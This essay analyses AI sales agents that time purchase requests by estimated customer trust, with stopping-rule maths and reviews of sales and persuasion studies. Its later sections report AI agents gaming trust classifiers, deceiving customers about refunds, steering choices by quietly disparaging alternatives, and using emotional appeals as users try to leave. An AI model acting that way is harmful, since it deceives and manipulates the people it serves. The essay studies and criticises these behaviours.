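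In *Detecting Distrust Towards the Skills of a Virtual Assistant Using Speech* (2020), a classifier used these recordings to tell which assistant a person was talking to. It was correct up to 76% of the time when it had a whole series of questions, but close to chance on a single question of about five seconds. On recordings made at home, it did no better than chance. The 76% result also depended on adjusting for each speaker's normal voice using recordings from both conditions, and a shop wouldn't have a recording of how a new customer sounds when they distrust someone.

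People also find this task hard. Ten psychology researchers and practitioners listened to paired recordings from the same experiment and tried to pick the one addressed to the less trustworthy assistant. Their agreement with one another was 0.116, on a scale where 0 is chance. *Nonverbal Behaviors "Speak" Relational Messages of Dominance, Trust, and Composure*, a study of voices and faces in group discussions, reports that its best classifier of trust reached a "paltry" 66%.

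### Politeness and loneliness

Even with good labels, the same message can mean different things from different people. "Thanks, that's really helpful" may be a polite customer's way of ending the conversation. A challenge to a claim lowers the estimate in the worked example, but it may show that the customer still has some trust in the agent, since a customer who had given up wouldn't bother to argue.

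Loneliness is a more serious problem because it leads customers to share personal details, the signal that affects the estimate most. Suppose that 30% of trusting customers share a personal detail and 10% of the others do, which gives the ratio of 3 in the example. A lonely customer might share one 60% of the time whether or not they trust the agent. The ratio for that customer is 1, so the estimate should stay at 0.49 after they mention the divorce. An agent that doesn't know they are lonely raises it to 0.74 and asks for the sale.

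The agent will therefore ask lonely and talkative customers for a sale too early, and it may never ask a reserved customer who trusts it completely. Similarly, CSI moved on to suggestions and persuasion sooner with simulated customers who talked freely, and asked more questions of those who said little.

### Calibration

A classifier can be calibrated, meaning its stated probabilities match what happens, without being able to tell customers apart. In the survey by Islam and colleagues, 45% of people were willing to share personal data, so a classifier that gave everyone 0.45 would be calibrated but useless for deciding whom to ask. The opposite failure is also common. An agent that counts talkativeness as evidence of trust several times over may rank its customers in roughly the right order, but its probabilities will be too extreme.

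Developers can correct such scores by comparing them with labelled cases. Islam and colleagues used isotonic regression, which replaces each raw score with the frequency observed among people with similar scores while keeping the scores in order. They report a close match between the corrected probabilities and the survey answers. With 122 people, dividing the scores into ten bands would leave about 12 people in each, so a single different answer would shift a band by eight percentage points. Calibrated probabilities can also be misread. In one of their published examples, the system labels a person with a probability of 0.412 "Trust", although most people with that score would refuse to share their data.

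An estimate can also be calibrated on average but wrong for every group of customers. If reserved customers with a score of 0.70 trust the agent 90% of the time and talkative ones with the same score 50% of the time, and the shop has equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 70%, which matches the score. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check calibration separately by demographic group or industry.

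A sales rule creates a further difficulty because the agent acts the first time the estimate reaches the threshold. Suppose a language model's score for a customer varies randomly around 0.60 from turn to turn, with a standard deviation of 0.10, while the customer's trust doesn't change. The score has about a 16% chance of reaching 0.70 on any one turn but about a 97% chance of reaching it at least once in 20 turns, so an agent that waits for a high score will eventually get one by luck. The shop would have to check calibration on the turns when the agent asks for a sale, since a check on randomly chosen turns would miss this error.

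### Evidence that the agent produces itself

The likelihood ratio of 3 for a budget applies to customers who volunteer one. If the agent asks "What's your budget?", most customers will answer, whether or not they trust it. Suppose 90% of trusting customers and 75% of the others answer. The ratio is then only 1.2, and an answer should raise the estimate from 0.30 to 0.34. An agent that applies the ratio of 3 to every mention of a budget will raise the estimate to 0.56 instead, and it can repeat this error with each new question.

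An agent can also affect how much personal detail people share. People tend to answer one disclosure with another, as REA's designers knew, so more users will tell an agent about their bad backs if it claims to have had one itself. The agent's design can have this effect before it asks anything. Dubiel and colleagues cite an experiment in which giving a chatbot a human-sounding name rather than a robotic one made people significantly more likely to trust it and to share their bank details with it. A shop could therefore raise its trust estimates by renaming the agent, without improving its advice.

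The shop could in principle solve this by calculating each ratio given the agent's last remark, as an input-output model allows. But a language model rarely produces exactly the same remark twice, so the shop would have to group the remarks into types and collect enough labelled replies to each type.

The problem gets worse when developers reward the agent for a high estimate. In *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026), a persuasive agent infers the other person's intentions, desires and beliefs at every turn, and a turn counts as a success if the person's desire moves toward the agent's goal. Kraus and colleagues trained their business adviser by adding 20 points whenever the classifier rated the player's trust at 5 and subtracting 20 whenever the rating was 1. The adviser could earn at most 15 points for helping the player succeed at a step.

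Rewards like these favour any behaviour that raises the trust estimate, even if trust itself doesn't increase. Kraus and colleagues tested their adviser only on simulated players. The same classifier determined both the reward and those players' trust levels, so an adviser that had learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes would have passed the test.

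## Choosing the threshold and the moment to ask

The mattress shop set its threshold at 0.70 without giving a reason. It could instead calculate the threshold from what it earns from a sale, what it loses from a refusal and what the agent might gain by waiting. The calculation below assumes the trust estimate p is calibrated.

### The threshold from the seller's payoffs

Suppose that a sale earns the shop 100 and a refused request costs it 20 in lost goodwill. When the agent asks, a customer who trusts it buys with probability 0.40 and one who doesn't buys with probability 0.05. All four numbers are invented. The chance of a sale is then

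s = 0.40p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.35p.

The shop gains 100 with probability s and loses 20 otherwise, so asking is worth

100s − 20(1 − s) = 120s − 20.

Never asking is worth 0, so asking is better once s exceeds 1/6, which happens when p passes 0.33. If waiting one more turn is worth 10, asking now has to be worth more than 10, which raises the threshold for p to 0.57.

| Trust estimate | Chance of a sale | Value of asking |
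|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.12 | −5.6 |
| 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.57 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 0.70 | 0.295 | 15.4 |
| 0.90 | 0.365 | 23.8 |

At 0.33, the agent asks people who probably don't trust it, and five in six will refuse. The shop still breaks even because one sale makes up for five refusals. A threshold of 0.70 makes sense for this shop only if waiting is worth about 15.

More generally, if a sale earns G, a refusal costs L and waiting is worth W, the agent should ask when

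s > (L + W) / (G + L).

The best threshold depends heavily on the cost of a refusal. If that cost is 50 instead of 20, the agent should never ask when trust is below 0.81. If it is 5, asking is better than staying silent at any level of trust. The cost is also hard to estimate, since a shop can count its sales but not the customers who would have come back if they hadn't been asked.

A higher profit on a sale lowers the threshold. If a refusal still costs 20, an item that earns 50 has a break-even estimate of 0.67, while one that earns 500 is worth offering to everybody. But customers need more trust when they have more at stake, so an expensive product may be less likely to sell. That would raise the seller's threshold again, but the shop itself has to include this effect in the probabilities.

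### Asking as an optimal stopping problem

The value of 10 for waiting was an assumption. To calculate it, the shop has to work out what the agent would do after the next message, which depends on what it would do after the one following that. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem: at each step, a decision-maker either stops and takes what is on offer or waits for something better. The general solution is a Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

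V_t(h_t) = max{ q_t , w_t + E[V_{t+1}(h_{t+1}) | h_t, wait] }, with V_T(h_T) = q_T.

Here h_t is the conversation up to turn t, and V_t is the most the agent can expect to earn from that point. q_t is the payoff for stopping now, and w_t is the payoff for letting one more turn pass, which is usually negative because time costs something. E is the average over everything that might happen next, and T is the last turn. For the mattress agent, q_t is 120s − 20, or 0 if giving up without asking would be better.

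Suppose the trust estimate is 0.50, so that asking now is worth 7. The customer's next message will move the estimate to 0.74 or 0.26, with equal probability. At 0.74, asking is worth 17.1. At 0.26, it would lose 3.1, so the agent stays silent and gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth 8.5 on average, which is better than asking now. If there is a 10% chance that the customer leaves first, waiting is worth 7.7 and is still better. If the chance is 20%, waiting is worth 6.8, so the agent should ask now.

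In this example, waiting helps only because the agent might decide not to ask after reading the next message. If the message could move the estimate only to 0.60 or 0.40, the agent would ask either way and would gain nothing by waiting.

Waiting can also be worthwhile because trust grows. If one more good answer raises the estimate from 0.50 to 0.60, asking on the next turn is worth 11.2, or 10.1 after allowing for a 10% chance that the customer leaves, which is about the value assumed earlier. The calculation gives the same result whether trust rises because the agent explained the returns policy or because it praised the customer's taste. A shop that adopts version B of the rule, in which the agent waits without trying to raise trust, will calculate that version C is worth more.

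The best threshold also changes during the conversation. When the customer types that they have to go, the agent gains nothing by waiting, so the threshold drops to 0.33. A fixed threshold of 0.70 does not adjust for this, but an agent that follows the equation will tend to make its request just as people are trying to leave.

### An agent that learned when to give up

The most detailed application of this theory to sales conversations is about the opposite decision, when to abandon a call. In *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025) studied 11,627 calls in which 79 salespeople at a European telecommunications firm offered mobile customers a new electricity contract. Only 5.5% of the calls ended in a sale. Failed calls lasted almost three minutes on average and took up 82% of the time.

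The stopping agent is a version of the language model GPT-4.1 that reads the transcript during the call and never talks to the customer. At 60 and 90 seconds it chooses to wait or quit. A more aggressive version can also quit at 30 seconds. A completed sale is worth 1, and waiting subtracts what the same time would have earned on other calls. Since the average call lasted 195 seconds, 30 seconds of waiting subtracts about 0.0085 of a sale.

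Nobody can solve the Bellman equation directly for transcripts because there are too many possible conversations. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, tends to be unstable with large language models. Manzoor and colleagues instead worked out when quitting each past call would have earned the most. With these payoffs, that means quitting a failed call at the first opportunity and staying on a call that led to a sale. They trained GPT-4.1 to imitate these decisions from the transcript so far. They then set a threshold for the model's probability of quitting at each checkpoint, working backwards from the last one.

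The agent was tested on 2,438 other calls, which had taken 128 hours and produced 132 sales. The version with two checkpoints would have kept 128 of those sales and saved 46 hours. If the salespeople had spent those hours on new calls, expected sales would have risen by 33%. The version with three checkpoints would have saved 69 hours and raised expected sales by 37%, but would have kept only 110 of the 132 sales.

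The paper's abstract reports 54% less time on failed calls "while preserving nearly all sales". The results section gives 54% as the cut in total call time, for the version that loses one sale in six. The extra sales are also hypothetical, because Manzoor and colleagues calculated them from recordings, assuming that new calls would be as long and as successful as the old ones. In another campaign six months later, the three-checkpoint agent would have kept 275 of 405 sales, so its 16% gain there depends entirely on that assumption.

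Hanging up after a fixed time did worse than the salespeople's own judgement. Classifiers built on the same GPT-4.1, with thresholds chosen to predict failure as accurately as possible, did better than the salespeople but worse than the stopping agent. The threshold should therefore reflect the consequences of each kind of mistake, not just overall accuracy.

### How the salespeople misjudged their calls

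The salespeople mostly stayed on calls too long. They quit 11% of the test calls at 60 seconds, whereas the two-checkpoint agent would have quit 75%. A separate model predicted each call's risk of failure from its first minute. The riskiest 60% of calls all failed, and the salespeople spent 55 hours on them.

The salespeople seemed to be waiting for one phrase, "no me interesa" ("I'm not interested"). Its words were the best predictors of a salesperson giving up on a call, but the phrase came up in the first minute of only 7.4% of failed calls. The agent used less obvious signs, which changed during the call. At 30 seconds it relied on whether the salesperson had reached the right person, at 60 on whether that person was interested, and at 90 on their reasons for refusing. A shop that waits for a customer to say "I'll take it" could similarly miss less obvious signs that the customer is ready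 to buy.

Time pressure didn't improve the salespeople's judgement. Their calls were 94 seconds shorter on average near the end of a shift, but they shortened the most promising calls the most, when they should have cut short the ones most likely to fail. The unpromising calls were already short, which may explain part of this.

Manzoor and colleagues conclude that people struggle to judge a call while also conducting it. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the recordings how many failed calls would have succeeded with a more persistent salesperson, and the agent learns to treat every failed call as unwinnable.

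### From quitting to asking

Hindsight can help determine when an agent should have quit a call, because waiting to quit doesn't change the call. If a call led to a sale after ten minutes, we know that staying on the line at any earlier point would have led to that sale. But asking for a purchase changes the conversation. If the agent asked after the ninth message and the customer bought, nobody knows whether the customer would have agreed or closed the window if asked after the fifth.

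A shop would therefore have to experiment. Among customers with an estimate of 0.60, it could ask a random half immediately and the rest two messages later, then compare how many in each group buy, refuse or leave. Manzoor and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that steers the conversation would need data from its own interactions, a more complex training method, and a way to evaluate one policy using data collected under another.

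The payoffs would change too. A chatbot's time is worth little, so the main risk of waiting is that the customer leaves. Refusals need their own penalty. The agent can ask again after a refusal, so if a second request often succeeds, the penalty for the first refusal should be less than 20, and the agent should start asking earlier. The stopping equation describes a single request, so a shop that allows repeated requests needs a larger model that includes what happens after each refusal.

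The trust estimate, however, might not be necessary. The stopping agent decides directly from the transcript, and an agent that learned from enough experiments could decide when to ask in the same way.

### Written rules and learned timing

Some designers write the timing rule by hand. Chang and Chen (2024), in *Injecting Salesperson's Dialogue Strategies in Large Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a model to chat until the user hints at wanting something, such as to see a film, and then to steer the conversation towards it. The model hands over to a booking system only when the user says explicitly that they want it.

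*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Trust Gate" for the AI agent of a Chinese matchmaking platform that sells its services to parents of unmarried adults. The agent may try to close the sale only after the parent has begun to discuss specific requirements for a match, which is the fourth step on a ladder of trust. Without the gate, the agent tried to close in 72 of 100 chats. In half of those, the parent was still on the first step, doing little more than replying to messages. These figures are rough because a language model assigned the steps and no human checked them.

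Other developers leave the timing to training, but SalesRLAgent and AI-Salesman are not examples of this, although they sound like it. *SalesRLAgent* (Nandakishor M, 2025) describes its system as reinforcement learning. The system outputs the probability of a sale at each turn and is rewarded for accuracy. That probability could serve as s in the equation above, but a person or another program still has to decide when to ask. In *AI-Salesman*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a telemarketing model, but rewarded it for matching an expert's reference reply. The model can learn the timing in those replies without learning whether anyone bought.

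The commercial sales agent Javo was trained partly on 190,000 pairs of seller messages from similar points in real conversations, according to its founder, Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*. In each pair, one message came before the customer moved towards a purchase and the other before the customer stalled or left, and the model learned to prefer the first. On live websites, Javo proposed a concrete next step, such as adding an item to the basket, in 88% of conversations, compared with 68% for a general-purpose model with the same tools. Javo also asked about the customer's needs before recommending anything more often, in 82% of conversations compared with 61%, so it had learned more than to push for a sale. But a message that comes before a purchase didn't necessarily cause it, so training on such pairs can reward a request merely because the customer had already decided to buy.

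SPAR, a system for selling to merchants on Alibaba's wholesale platform, learns without retraining its language model. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SPAR*, gave it a list of sales strategies and a confidence score for each:

confidence = (1 + successes) / (2 + trials).

A strategy that works in seven of eight trials scores 0.80. The system promotes strategies that do well and retires those that do badly. One promoted strategy, offering a trial programme when a merchant hesitates, is partly a rule about timing. The score counts only outcomes that a language model attributes to the strategy, so a bad strategy will not be retired if the model keeps attributing its failures to the merchant's budget.

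The clearest case of learned timing comes from a simulated market. In *Learning to Sell*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a seller to bargain with three buyers over three products, without a rule for when to close a deal. The seller could send seven messages in total, and each buyer could buy only one product. Its reward was the share of possible profit it captured, with a penalty for breaking rules such as the ban on selling below cost.

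Early in training, the seller closed fewer deals because it started rejecting low opening offers. The number recovered as it learned to make counter-offers. By the end, it sold 64.7% of the products and captured 42.5% of the possible profit. GPT-5.4 sold 78.1% but captured only 31.5% because it accepted worse offers. The trained seller had learned that an early deal can rule out a better one later, which the Bellman equation represents as the value of waiting.

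### What the equation leaves out

The equation includes the customer only as a probability of buying and, like the original rule, has no term for how well the product suits them. If the overstocked extra-firm model is worth 150 to the shop because it clears the warehouse, the break-even trust estimate falls from 0.33 to 0.19. By this equation, the agent should then ask the customer sooner to buy the mattress that suits them least. A shop could add a term for the customer's loss, but its own payoffs give it no reason to unless the loss leads to a return or a complaint.

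Some losses appear only after the purchase, so a payoff that ends at the purchase misses them. On the matchmaking platform, Chen and colleagues found trust problems after the purchase in half of the successful conversations with human agents, and 43% mentioned a refund. A system trained on first purchases would count all of these conversations as successes.

The simulated market has the same gap, since only the seller's gain counts towards the reward. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a buyer offers $40 for the cheapest of three video recorders. The seller refuses, steers the buyer to a more expensive one and sells it for $140. The buyer privately values that recorder at $147.60 and so gains $7.60, while the seller makes $84.01. The buyer still gains because simulated buyers know exactly what each product is worth to them, whereas the mattress customer relies on the agent to find out.

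Training on sales can also make a model less honest. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained language models to compete for simulated customers and found that a 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, despite instructions to stay truthful. The study measured what the models claimed, not when they asked for a sale. But if customers buy more readily late at night, when they are too tired to check, training a model's timing on sales alone would reward it for asking then. The shop would end up with part of version D without anyone having written a threshold.

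## Whether trust and timing change what people buy

The mattress shop's calculation was based on the assumption that a customer who trusts the agent is eight times as likely to buy as one who doesn't. A trust threshold makes commercial sense only if trusting customers are more likely to buy and waiting for trust earns more than asking at another moment. The results from REA gave little support for either idea, since its small talk didn't change what people would pay even when it raised their trust. Other experiments had more participants, and some measured real purchases, but most tested only one part of the rule.

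### What makes customers open up and what makes them trust

In *Intimate Exchanges*, Moon (2000) studied how computers can get consumers to reveal intimate information. The first of two experiments found that reciprocity (the computer offers information as well as asking for it) and sequence (the order of the exchange) affected whether people would do so. A mattress agent that used both might admit that it often misjudges how firm people like their beds, then ask about the customer's bedroom, and then about their aches and pains.

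In the second experiment, Moon found evidence that exchanging intimate information can affect how consumers behave in later interactions. This supports the general idea behind REA, that the early part of a conversation changes how people respond to the rest. But it doesn't show that trust caused the change. Someone who has confided in a computer might follow its next suggestion because they trust it or because they feel they owe it something, and a customer who buys out of obligation may not believe what it says about the product.

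*Design of a Product Recommendation Virtual Agent That Induces User's Trust* (Matsui and Yamada, 2017) examines which behaviours of an online shop's animated assistant make people trust it. Its trust transition model has two parts, the user's emotion and how knowledgeable the user thinks the agent is. The agent can change the user's emotion by smiling and gesturing, and can change how knowledgeable it seems by giving long descriptions of the product.

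Three experiments tested the model. In the first, the agent didn't smile, gesture or give long descriptions, and users' trust didn't change. In the second, it smiled and gestured from the start and added the long descriptions halfway through. Users then began to see it as more knowledgeable, and their trust changed too. In the third, the agent gave the descriptions first and added the smiles halfway through, which changed users' emotions but not their trust.

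Matsui and Yamada concluded that trust depends on both emotion and knowledge. It seems to me that their results fit a simpler explanation at least as well, which is that the product descriptions accounted for most of the effect on trust.

The smiles may also have come too late in the third experiment to add anything. The experiments measured trust, not purchases, and a long description can make an agent seem knowledgeable even when it is wrong. The mattress shop may gain more trust by explaining why cheap foam sags than by being friendly.

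### Pacing and purchases

Chen and colleagues, who proposed the Trust Gate for a matchmaking platform, had records of who paid. Of 59,316 conversations between parents and the platform's human sales staff, 319 had led to a verified payment. From these records, the researchers drew 25 conversations that ended in payment and 35 that didn't. A language model scored each one from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, and the researchers checked which scores were associated with payment.

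| Quality of the conversation | Correlation with payment |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the parent needs | 0.37 |
| Pacing | 0.35 |
| Empathy | 0.18 |
| Accuracy about the product | 0.16 |
| Handling objections | 0.14 |
| Consistency with the brand | 0.14 |
| Remembering earlier messages | 0.02 |

Pacing means judging when to move the sale forward and when to hold back. Of the seven qualities tested, only pacing and finding out needs had correlations that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Among conversations of the same length, one extra point for pacing was associated with about 3.2 times the odds of payment. This estimate is imprecise because there were only 60 conversations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 7.2).

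This is the most direct evidence that timing matters to sales, but the cause could run the other way. A parent who already wants the service rarely refuses anything, so the salesperson has few refusals to push past and scores well for pacing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem; they controlled for conversation length but had no measure of how keen each parent was at the start.

The platform's AI agent paced its sales pitches poorly. In six of the ten conversations that Chen and colleagues examined closely, the parent rejected the pitch at least three times and the agent kept going. In seven, the agent expressed sympathy and immediately followed it with a purchase link. Its individual replies, however, were about as good as a human's. When the researchers compared the agent's next reply with a human's at 50 points in successful conversations, the agent won 19 times, lost 19 times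 and tied 12 times.

Chen and colleagues then added the Trust Gate to the agent's instructions, along with limits on repeated pitches and rules for recognising a refusal. In the version they approved for use, the pacing score rose from 2.56 to 2.70. They didn't measure whether the changes affected sales, and left a randomised test to future work.

Instructing a model to sell can lead it to make sales requests more often without improving its judgement. Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, reports a very small pilot of such instructions. Tannenbaum works for Aiso, a company commercially associated with the sales agent Javo, and so has an interest in showing that general-purpose models sell badly. The pilot gave GPT-5-nano fictional product briefs under two sets of instructions. One told it to act as a truthful general assistant, and the other to act as a responsible sales representative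 and propose a specific next step.

The model gave a complete pair of answers for five briefs. It proposed a concrete next step in all five as a seller and in two as an assistant. A difference this size could easily be chance (p = 0.25). The seller's instructions also asked for a next step, so the difference mostly shows that the model followed them. No customers took part, so the pilot can't show whether the extra offers would have led to any sales.

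The model clearly chose the right product in only three of five cases, whether it was instructed to act as a seller or as an assistant. In one case, a customer choosing an office said they might outgrow it after six months. As a seller, the model recommended a 24-month contract because the monthly price was lower, and offered to lock it in. The model had no tools for placing orders or making bookings, but it offered to do such things in four of the five cases as a seller and in two as an assistant.

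Without such instructions, general-purpose models tend to wait for the customer to bring up buying. Tannenbaum also checked GPT-5.4's answers to 383 purchase-related prompts for phrases such as "book a demo". They appeared in answers to 7 of the 42 prompts that mentioned buying or booking, but in none of the answers to the 221 that asked only for a recommendation. Waiting for the customer to mention buying is itself a timing rule, and it doesn't require estimating the customer's trust.

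Tannenbaum also summarises a field trial of Javo that randomly assigned visitors on 100 websites and covered 14.8 million visits. Among visitors who engaged with an agent, Javo's sales rate was 21.6% higher than that of a general-purpose model with the same tools. The trial measured real purchases, although the company ran it. It doesn't identify why Javo sold more, so it can't show whether the timing of its offers mattered.

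### Answering questions and promoting products

A shop can sell more through a chatbot without any special timing. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) analysed experiments on a large international shopping platform. One experiment, in September and October 2023, covered 44,614 customers who had tried to ask a question before buying. A random two-thirds reached a generative AI chatbot, while the rest got the platform's usual automatic notice that customer service was unavailable.

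About 7.3% of the customers who reached the chatbot bought something, compared with about 6.0% of those who got the notice, a relative increase of 21.7%. Sales per customer rose by 16.3%, or 27 cents. The chatbot brought in more buyers but did not significantly change how much each buyer spent. Fang and colleagues followed returns for a year and found no significant increase. The share of good ratings may have risen slightly (p < 0.10).

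The notice may have annoyed people and lost some sales, which would make the chatbot look better than it was. Fang and colleagues therefore also compared the chatbot with human staff and found that it performed about as well. Customers who reached the chatbot with a human as backup spent 11.5% more than those served only by humans, but the evidence for this difference is weaker (p < 0.10).

This is good evidence that answering customers' questions sells products, which is the main idea behind version A of the rule. It is much less informative about trust. The platform didn't share the conversations, so Fang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chatbot informed people or persuaded them, or when it suggested a purchase.

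Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, separated the effect of chatting from that of persuasion. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495. Their system randomly picked a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so sponsorship was unrelated to quality or to what the reader wanted. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

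| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that put sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat that put sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with a model instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with a model instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

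If people had chosen at random, about 20% would have picked a sponsored book. Chat alone made no significant difference to what people chose, but the instruction to persuade more than doubled the share who chose a sponsored book. The warning and labels reduced that share by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact sponsored, counted as zero for anyone who noticed no promotion.

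The models persuaded people largely by making the unsponsored books look worse. They added caveats to these books and described them briefly and flatly, and people were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the models did this more. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. The models rarely fabricated information. A mattress agent could do the same by spending a paragraph on the hybrid and saying only that some people like a rival mattress. Version C of the rule, which allows only truthful means, would permit this because every sentence could be true.

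Each of these models had one short session with a stranger and no trust threshold to meet, so an agent doesn't need one to change what people choose. But Salvi and colleagues didn't measure trust or vary the timing, so a model that waited for trust might have done better still. They note that repeated sessions could strengthen the effect by building trust, or could make customers more sceptical.

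It is also unclear how much the participants cared about their choice. At the end, they could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, with no significant differences between groups, and Salvi and colleagues took this as a sign that persuasion had created real conviction. But the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, and about two-thirds of participants took the dollar. People may resist persuasion more when spending their own money on something expensive, such as a £560 mattress.

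Participants could choose again after learning which books were sponsored and what the experiment was about. In each group that had faced persuasion, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one-seventh. In the search group, it fell by only 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. Some people evidently thought less of their choice once they knew how the agent had influenced it.

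### What happens to customers who trust the agent

Trust may determine which customers an agent can mislead, even if it does little to increase sales overall. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 language models as customer-service agents in eight areas, including refunds, subscriptions and debt collection. In 64 of its 112 cases, the customer was owed something the company preferred not to give, such as a refund to their card.

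Before each conversation, the researchers checked that the agent knew what the customer was owed, so that they wouldn't mistake ignorance for lying. They then gave the agent a business reason to deny the claim, without telling it to lie. The customer was another language model, which started with high, medium or low trust. A customer with low trust was more likely to look up the policy and challenge the agent.

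The customer's trust made little difference to how often the agents lied. Across all 18 models, the rate was about 24% to 25% at every trust level. The rate varied far more between models. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 never lied in these conditions, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half the cases.

Trust did change whether the lies worked. Among the 11 models that lied most, about 18% of lies succeeded with low-trust customers and 58% with high-trust ones. Customers detected 72% of the lies when their trust was low and 32% when it was high. At their average lying rate of about 38%, these models therefore deceived roughly 7% of low-trust customers and 22% of high-trust ones.

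The researchers programmed trusting customers to check less, which built much of this result into the simulation. We therefore can't use the figures to estimate how many real customers would believe a lie. The simulation does illustrate the danger of overtrust that Lee and See described, and it shows that an agent can harm trusting customers more than others even when it treats everyone the same.

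A sales agent with a trust threshold might treat trusting customers differently, however. The models in this test never saw the customer's trust level and could only guess at it from the conversation, whereas the mattress agent has a trust score. If the shop rewarded that agent for sales, it could learn to save its least reliable claims for customers with a score of 0.90, and lying rates might no longer stay flat as trust rises. The test was not designed to show this, but with a small change, researchers could give the agent the customer's trust level and see whether it lies more to those who trust it.

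### Appeals timed to the goodbye

An agent that follows the stopping equation tends to make its sales request just as the customer is leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied something similar in companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support. These apps make money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they benefit when people stay longer.

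De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o pose as a user, exchange four messages with an app's chatbot, and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times for each of six apps. In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies to the goodbye used emotional appeals to keep the user there, such as guilt or a hint of something left to say. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this. Because the appeals came so early in the conversation, they weren't limited to users who had grown attached.

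To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. On average, those who got a polite farewell sent 0.2 more messages and stayed another 16 seconds. Those told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.6 more messages and stayed another 98 seconds. Curiosity explained part of the effect, but enjoyment didn't. Across all the emotional appeals, about three-quarters of those who wrote back repeated that they were leaving.

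The next experiment comes closest to testing whether an agent needs to build a relationship before a well-timed appeal. It randomly assigned 1,160 people to chat for either 5 or 15 minutes before the goodbye. In both groups, people stayed longer when the agent hinted that it had something left to say, and the extra ten minutes of chat made no detectable difference.

That is a modest problem for the idea that an agent must earn trust before its timing can work. Ten more minutes with a chatbot may not raise trust much, and De Freitas and colleagues didn't measure trust. People also risk less by reading one more message than by buying a mattress. Still, an agent could easily adapt the tactic to sales by telling a departing customer that it hasn't mentioned one thing about the hybrid.

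A shop might not hear many complaints if it did. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of these farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. A chatbot that pretended to grab the user's arm scored 74 out of 100, compared with 46 for a neutral goodbye. The hint of something left to say, which had kept people longest, was among the least likely to drive them away. It scored 43, no worse than the neutral goodbye, although people saw it as more manipulative.

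### Testing the trust gate itself

None of these studies compares a purchase request that waits for trust with the same request at a fixed turn. Chen and colleagues came closest by proposing a trust threshold, but they haven't reported its effect on sales. The mattress shop could run the comparison with one agent and one wording of the request. The agent would ask a random half of customers to buy when the trust estimate first reached 0.70, and the other half after the fifth message, whatever the estimate.

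The shop would have to count every customer in each group, including those the agent never asked. Take an invented example with 1,000 customers in each group. In the gated group, 400 reach the threshold and 120 of them buy. In the fixed-turn group, 800 are still chatting after the fifth message and 160 of them buy. The gate does better among customers who were asked (30% buy, compared with 20%) but worse among all customers (12%, compared with 16%).

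| | Trust gate | Fixed turn |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 400 | 800 |
| Sales | 120 | 160 |
| Sales per request | 30% | 20% |
| Refusals | 280 | 640 |
| Payoff if a refusal costs 20 | 6,400 | 3,200 |
| Payoff if a refusal costs 5 | 10,600 | 12,800 |

Asking for a sale only once trust reaches a threshold gets more sales per request than asking at a fixed turn, partly because the customers who are asked are keener to buy. It makes fewer sales overall. If a sale is worth 100, it earns more than the fixed turn when each refusal costs 20, but less when each refusal costs 5.

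Even if the gated group bought more, that wouldn't show that the trust estimate had helped, because the gate also changes how many people the agent asks and how late it asks them. A third group could separate these effects. Each customer in it would be randomly paired with a customer in the gated group and asked at the same turn as that customer, or not at all if that customer was never asked. Both groups would then get about the same number of requests at about the same times. If the gated group still bought more, the estimate must have picked out better moments or better customers.

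Even then, the estimate might be measuring readiness to buy rather than trust. The shop could test this by adding a group whose gate uses an estimate of purchase intent. If the two gates performed equally well, the shop would have little reason to track trust. The shop would also need to tell every group equally clearly that they were talking to a bot, since an earlier experiment that Chen and colleagues cite found that this disclosure cut purchases by more than 79%.

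If 6.0% of customers normally buy, as on the platform that Fang and colleagues studied, the experiment would need about 26,000 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6.6%. A big platform could reach that number in a few months, but a single mattress shop probably couldn't.

Chat records alone wouldn't be enough either. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examined 67 conversations in which people asked an AI assistant about something they might buy. The user sent a later message about the same purchase in only 18 of them, and none of those messages said that the user had bought anything, decided to buy or given up on buying. The shop would therefore have to link each chat to its payment records.

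The shop would also need to follow customers through the 60-night return period and ask them, including those who kept the mattress, whether it had suited them. Otherwise, an agent that sold the overstocked extra-firm mattress to tired customers at 11:40 p.m. might come out ahead in the comparison just because it made more sales.

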